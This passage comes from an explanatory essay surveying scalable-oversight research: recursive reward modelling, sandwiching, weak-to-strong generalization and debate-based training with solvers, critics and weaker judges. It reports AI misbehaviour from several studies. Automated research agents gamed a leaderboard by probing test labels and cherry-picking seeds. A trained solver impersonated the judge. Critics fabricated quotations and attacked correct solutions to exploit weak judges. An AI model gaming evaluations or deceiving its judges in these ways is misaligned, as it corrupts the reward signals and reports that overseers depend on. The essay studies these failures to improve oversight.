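Help of this kind builds on the premise behind reward modelling, that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues compare this to finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. Known methods can take exponentially long to find such a trip, but checking a proposed one is quick. The premise fails for yes-or-no questions, because checking a bare "yes" takes as much work as answering the question. Leike and colleagues argue that it holds again if the agent has to explain its answer.

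Recursive reward modelling, proposed in the same paper, applies the premise repeatedly. The user first trains an agent on a narrow task she can judge unaided. That agent helps her judge a second agent on a broader task, the second helps with a third, and so on. In one of the paper's examples, the final agent writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose. For the report summariser, one assistant could match each figure to its table and another could list the report's main findings, so the supervisor sees which ones the summary is missing.

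Leike and colleagues raise two objections themselves. Errors may accumulate, because each agent learns from judgements that an earlier, imperfect agent helped to make. A simple model shows what this depends on. Suppose each agent inherits a share c of the previous agent's error rate and adds 5 percentage points of its own:

eₖ = c · eₖ₋₁ + 5

The error rate reaches 50% after ten rounds if c is 1, but never exceeds 10% if c is 0.5. Leike and colleagues leave open whether training can correct itself in this way, and suggest ensembles or agents that look for earlier mistakes.

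The other objection is that the user may leave gaps when dividing up the evaluation. If no assistant checks some aspect of the work, training can push that aspect in any direction. For example, assistants that only check the figures in a summary will not notice that it omits the main finding. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a division and another point out what the division leaves out.

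Some work may be impossible to divide. A long argument can be wrong even when the judge cannot find a faulty step. Theorists designed the prover–estimator debate protocol to make such arguments less rewarding. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used it to train language-model agents on long texts and describe misaligned incentives, even though they had matched the rewards to the theory.

### Sandwiching

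To test whether help works, researchers need a judge who cannot do the task alone and someone else who can grade the result. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a design for this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without input from the experts, who only grade the outcome.

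Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants could chat with the model but not train it, and answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered specialised exam questions. The other answered questions about a story of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read it. With the model's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points above the model alone and up to 36 points above their own unaided scores. Each task had only 100 questions and four participants. The researchers had dropped a fifth person from each group for doing better unaided than the model, which broke the assumption that participants needed help.

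The two tasks test different kinds of help. The exam participants could read the whole question but lacked the knowledge to answer it. The story participants mostly lacked the text, and the assistant could tell them what was in it.

In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) pointed out that sandwiching will stop working once no expert is better than the model. He suggested taking an answer of unknown quality, adding a flaw and checking whether the judge prefers the original, though it is hard to make the flaws look natural. He also described an OpenAI experiment that trained critics on bugs people had inserted into code. The critics got much better at finding such bugs but did not clearly help people judge real solutions. People who used the critics were right slightly more often on average, but chance could explain the difference.

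### Weak labels and the performance gap recovered

The usual measure of success comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They gave the weak supervisor no help at all and relied on what the strong model already knew. A small model labels the data, a large model trains on those labels, and a copy of the large model trains on the true labels. Then

performance gap recovered = (large model on weak labels − small model) / (large model on true labels − small model)

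If the three accuracies are 75%, 60% and 90%, training on weak labels has recovered half the gap.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. On language-classification tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% when training also encouraged confident predictions. Results were poor on reward modelling, where the labels say which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Leike described the strong model as hardly better than its supervisor on this task, and took this as some evidence that ordinary RLHF will not scale.

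Burns and colleagues also listed reasons their results might not apply when people supervise superhuman models. The large models had been trained on a great deal of human writing, so the right answers were probably easier to elicit from them than superhuman knowledge would be. They may also have had little tendency to imitate a small model's mistakes, whereas future models will probably be good at predicting human mistakes.

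*Trust Functions* (2026) gives two reasons why a gap usually remains. The strong model can copy the weak model's errors, and the weak labels can leave out distinctions that the weak model does not represent. The paper's method uses the weak model's internal states to predict which of its labels are correct, and trains the strong model only on those. In several domains, the strong model performs nearly as well as it would if trained on true labels. Filtering removes wrong labels, but it cannot add distinctions that are missing from all the labels.

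In a follow-up, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents as the researchers. The paper reports that two people spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. Anthropic's summary of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), adds that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, neither of which the agents had used to develop it.

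One of the agents' better methods had recovered 78% of the chat gap, but in a full-scale trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system it added half a point, which was within the noise. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, partly from whether the strong model's own preference agrees with it, and then trains on the corrected labels. It can correct a label only if the strong model already leans towards the right answer, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that their simple way of asking the model for its preferences did not elicit them well enough.

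The agents also gamed the measure. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. Some changed the prediction for a single test example and checked whether the score rose to learn the correct label. Anthropic disqualified the hacks it detected. The mathematics and coding results are better evidence than the 97%, because there the researchers allowed changes to a method's settings but not to the method itself.

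### Training a solver against a critic

Debate training helps the judge while the agent learns. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

1. The solver reasons privately and writes a solution for the judge to read.
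2. The critic, which is the same policy with a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and gives eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour and the critic's reward is the rest. If six of the eight favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
5. Training updates the policy in both roles. The judge never changes.

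Kenton and colleagues compared this with training on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and with a gold-reward control that used the answer key. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

| Reward during training | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
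| Answer key (true reward) | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate added 2.1 of a possible 4.7 points, recovering 45% of the gap. Burns and colleagues measure the gap from the weak model's own accuracy, whereas the 45% is measured from the run without a critic, so their figures are not comparable with this one. Measured from the judge's own accuracy of 66.7%, the judge alone recovered 56% of the gap and the judge with a critic recovered 76%. The 45% is also uncertain because the true-reward peak comes from a single run. If that peak were 75.9%, the lower end of its interval, debate would have recovered 66% of the gap.

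The difference after the peak matters more than the 2-point difference at the peak, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for the rest of training.

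Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones has a coefficient of 0.61. If it later accepts 69 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones, its accuracy only falls from 84% to 72%, but the coefficient drops to 0.20. They found that the coefficient fell steadily when the judge worked alone and stayed stable for much longer when it had a critic.

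Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the solver exploited this judge sooner. A critic slowed the decline, and a third turn, in which the solver answered the critique, slowed it further. With three turns, the policy nearly matched the accuracy it had reached with the normal judge and two turns. The third turn had made no difference with the normal judge, which was already reliable enough.

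The transcripts are less encouraging than the scores. With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the solver replied in bold type and capitals. The judge still checked more of the mathematics when it saw the solver's reply than when it saw only the critique.

Debate also needed a word limit on critiques. In early runs without one, critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, but they also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error at length. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will exploit judges unless developers restrict the critics.

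Results differ on whether the critic has to learn too. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues got no benefit from fixed critics. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found that improving the solver against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both. The results may not conflict, because Gould, Martin and colleagues selected the best of several answers instead of training, and used different models and tasks. Both groups agree that extra turns can reduce exploitation of the judge.

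### Critics that exploit the judge

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment, in which a solver and a critic were trained on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, ending between a solver trained without a critic and one trained on the true reward. But the judge fared worse than in the earlier experiment, because in the four-turn version the critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. The critic often approved the solution in its first turn and attacked it in its last, when the solver could no longer reply.

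The solver could keep improving because its training compared solutions to the same problem with one another. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones, and later accepts 35% and 5%. If 80% of solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 80% to 47%. But a correct solution still earns 0.3 more reward on average than a wrong one, and subtracting the group's average reward removes the effect of the judge's harshness toward all solutions. The judge can therefore still provide useful rewards when its verdicts are too inaccurate to rely on.

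| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Solver and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, eight verdicts | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
| Problems | Hard for the starting policy | Mostly within the starting policy's ability |
| Length of critique | At most 150 words | Up to 768 tokens per turn |
| Last word | Critic, or solver with three turns | Critic |
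| Evidence | Four debate runs | One random seed |

Wells and colleagues attribute the failure to two rules of the game. The critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one, and the critic speaks last. Both rules also applied to the two-turn debates of Kenton and colleagues, where the judge stayed reliable for much longer, so the rules alone cannot explain the failure. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge or removed the word limit, critics did exploit the judge, so the judge's strength and the length of the critiques are more likely explanations. When Wells and colleagues used the 30-billion-parameter model as the judge, it too began to reject correct solutions, but more slowly and less often.

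Kenton and colleagues suggest another difference, that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems. They think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Nobody has varied these features one at a time. Wells and colleagues also warn that they put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the run without a critic.

### When a critique improves the label

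A debate can fail before any training begins if the critic gives the judge no useful information. In May, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic helps in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer, another criticised it, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged answers that the proposer defended with no critic present.

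The judge's score was its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge could not score well by accepting everything.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Problems the stronger model solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
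| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The last two changes could be due to chance, and the first shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairs, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often with the critic's help, and rejected correct answers about as often as before. Reducing wrong acceptances is more useful for a reward than reducing wrong rejections, because accepting a wrong answer reinforces it.

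Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet it benefited as much as judges that solved far more of their problems. The successful pairs differed from the others in two ways. Their critics were better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their judges checked what the critic wrote, while the two unsuccessful judges mostly repeated it. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking in at least 67% of cases without a critic but in at most 31% with one. Both differences appeared together in all five pairs, so the experiment cannot show which one matters. In a June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems and described the condition for success as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

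This seems to contradict Kenton and colleagues, who found that extra turns helped a weaker judge more. Help may benefit a judge most when the judge is weak enough to need it but able enough to check it. The two projects also measured different things. Elasky and colleagues scored verdicts on fixed answers, where a single critique gave the whole benefit and further turns left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairs. Kenton and colleagues measured how long the judge withstood a solver that was learning to exploit it, and extra turns may help with that.

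### Weak critics for a strong model

The roles can also be reversed, with the weak model criticising and the strong model deciding how to respond. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, argue that a weak supervisor can often point out a missing condition or a boundary case that needs checking, even when it doesn't know the answer. In their first experiments, published in June, the strong model answered, the weak model commented, and the strong model revised its answer. Neither model was trained during this process.

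| Test | Strong and weak model | First answer correct | Revised answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Phi-4 14B, Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Phi-4 14B, Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (mathematics) | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-1.7B | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The gain in mathematics is only two more problems out of 60. Revision also gives the strong model a second attempt, and Jin and colleagues did not test revision without any comment. To test bad comments, they looked for a comment on each problem that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and used it for all 16 of the model's attempts. On IFEval, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt was 78% without comments or revision, 91% with the ordinary comments and 88% with the bad ones, so most of the gain probably came from the second attempt. On the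 science questions the shares were 84%, 90% and 83%, so the content of the comments mattered there.

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer without a comment as it would have answered with a helpful one. Average accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% on IFEval. On 121 held-out science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last round.

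The method keeps a comment only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct. Checking correctness uses the true reward, which a developer with only a weak supervisor would not have. Training on correct answers can itself improve a model, and the experiments include no control that used the same filter without comments. The results therefore show that weak comments, once filtered, can be useful to a developer who can already recognise right answers, but not that a weak critic can replace that ability.

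### What a recovered gap reveals about the cause

Help changes what the judge sees, so success with help does not prove that the original feedback contained what the task required. Help can address either a weak reward model or a flawed reward signal. In the mathematics debates, the problem and the solution contained everything a capable judge would need, so the judge's mistakes were reward-model failures, and the critic made up for some of them. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the judges could not read the story, but checked quotations gave them parts of it, which helped to repair a signal failure. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage has tended to shrink in studies where the judge can read the passage, which suggests that part of the benefit came from finding evidence for the judge.

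The developer of the summariser can separate the two by giving the help in stages. Suppose the supervisor catches 20 of 100 misquoted figures unaided, and 85 with an assistant that opens the right table and points to the error. If she catches 80 with only the table open, she mainly lacked the table. If she catches 30, she had trouble finding the error even with the table open, and a reward model that saw the whole report might have done better. The developer can also have the assistant point to a random figure, to test whether she caught more errors just because the prompt made her read more carefully.

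Recovery can also come from what the strong model has already learned, as in weak-to-strong training. A good result then shows only that the labels identified the task well enough for the model to apply what it had learned. The same labels might not be enough to teach the task from scratch, so the method may fail on tasks the model has not already learned.

A gap may remain unrecovered because the critic missed the flaw, the judge ignored a correct critique, or the agent failed to learn from a reward that had become good enough. To find the cause, the developer can check the critic's verdicts against an answer key, show the judge expert-written critiques, and compare the agent with a control trained on the gold reward with the same settings. If the judge still errs after reading a correct and complete critique, a better critic will not help.

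Kenton and colleagues ran part of this test. They trained the critic on the true answers while the solver stayed fixed. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Some of the missing 55% may therefore come from how the judge responds to good advice. Some may also come from the training, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and trained the solver on only half of each batch. Kenton and colleagues do not know why accuracy levelled off below the control.

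Without an answer key, the developer can see whether help changes the supervisor's verdicts, but cannot calculate how much of the gap the help has closed.
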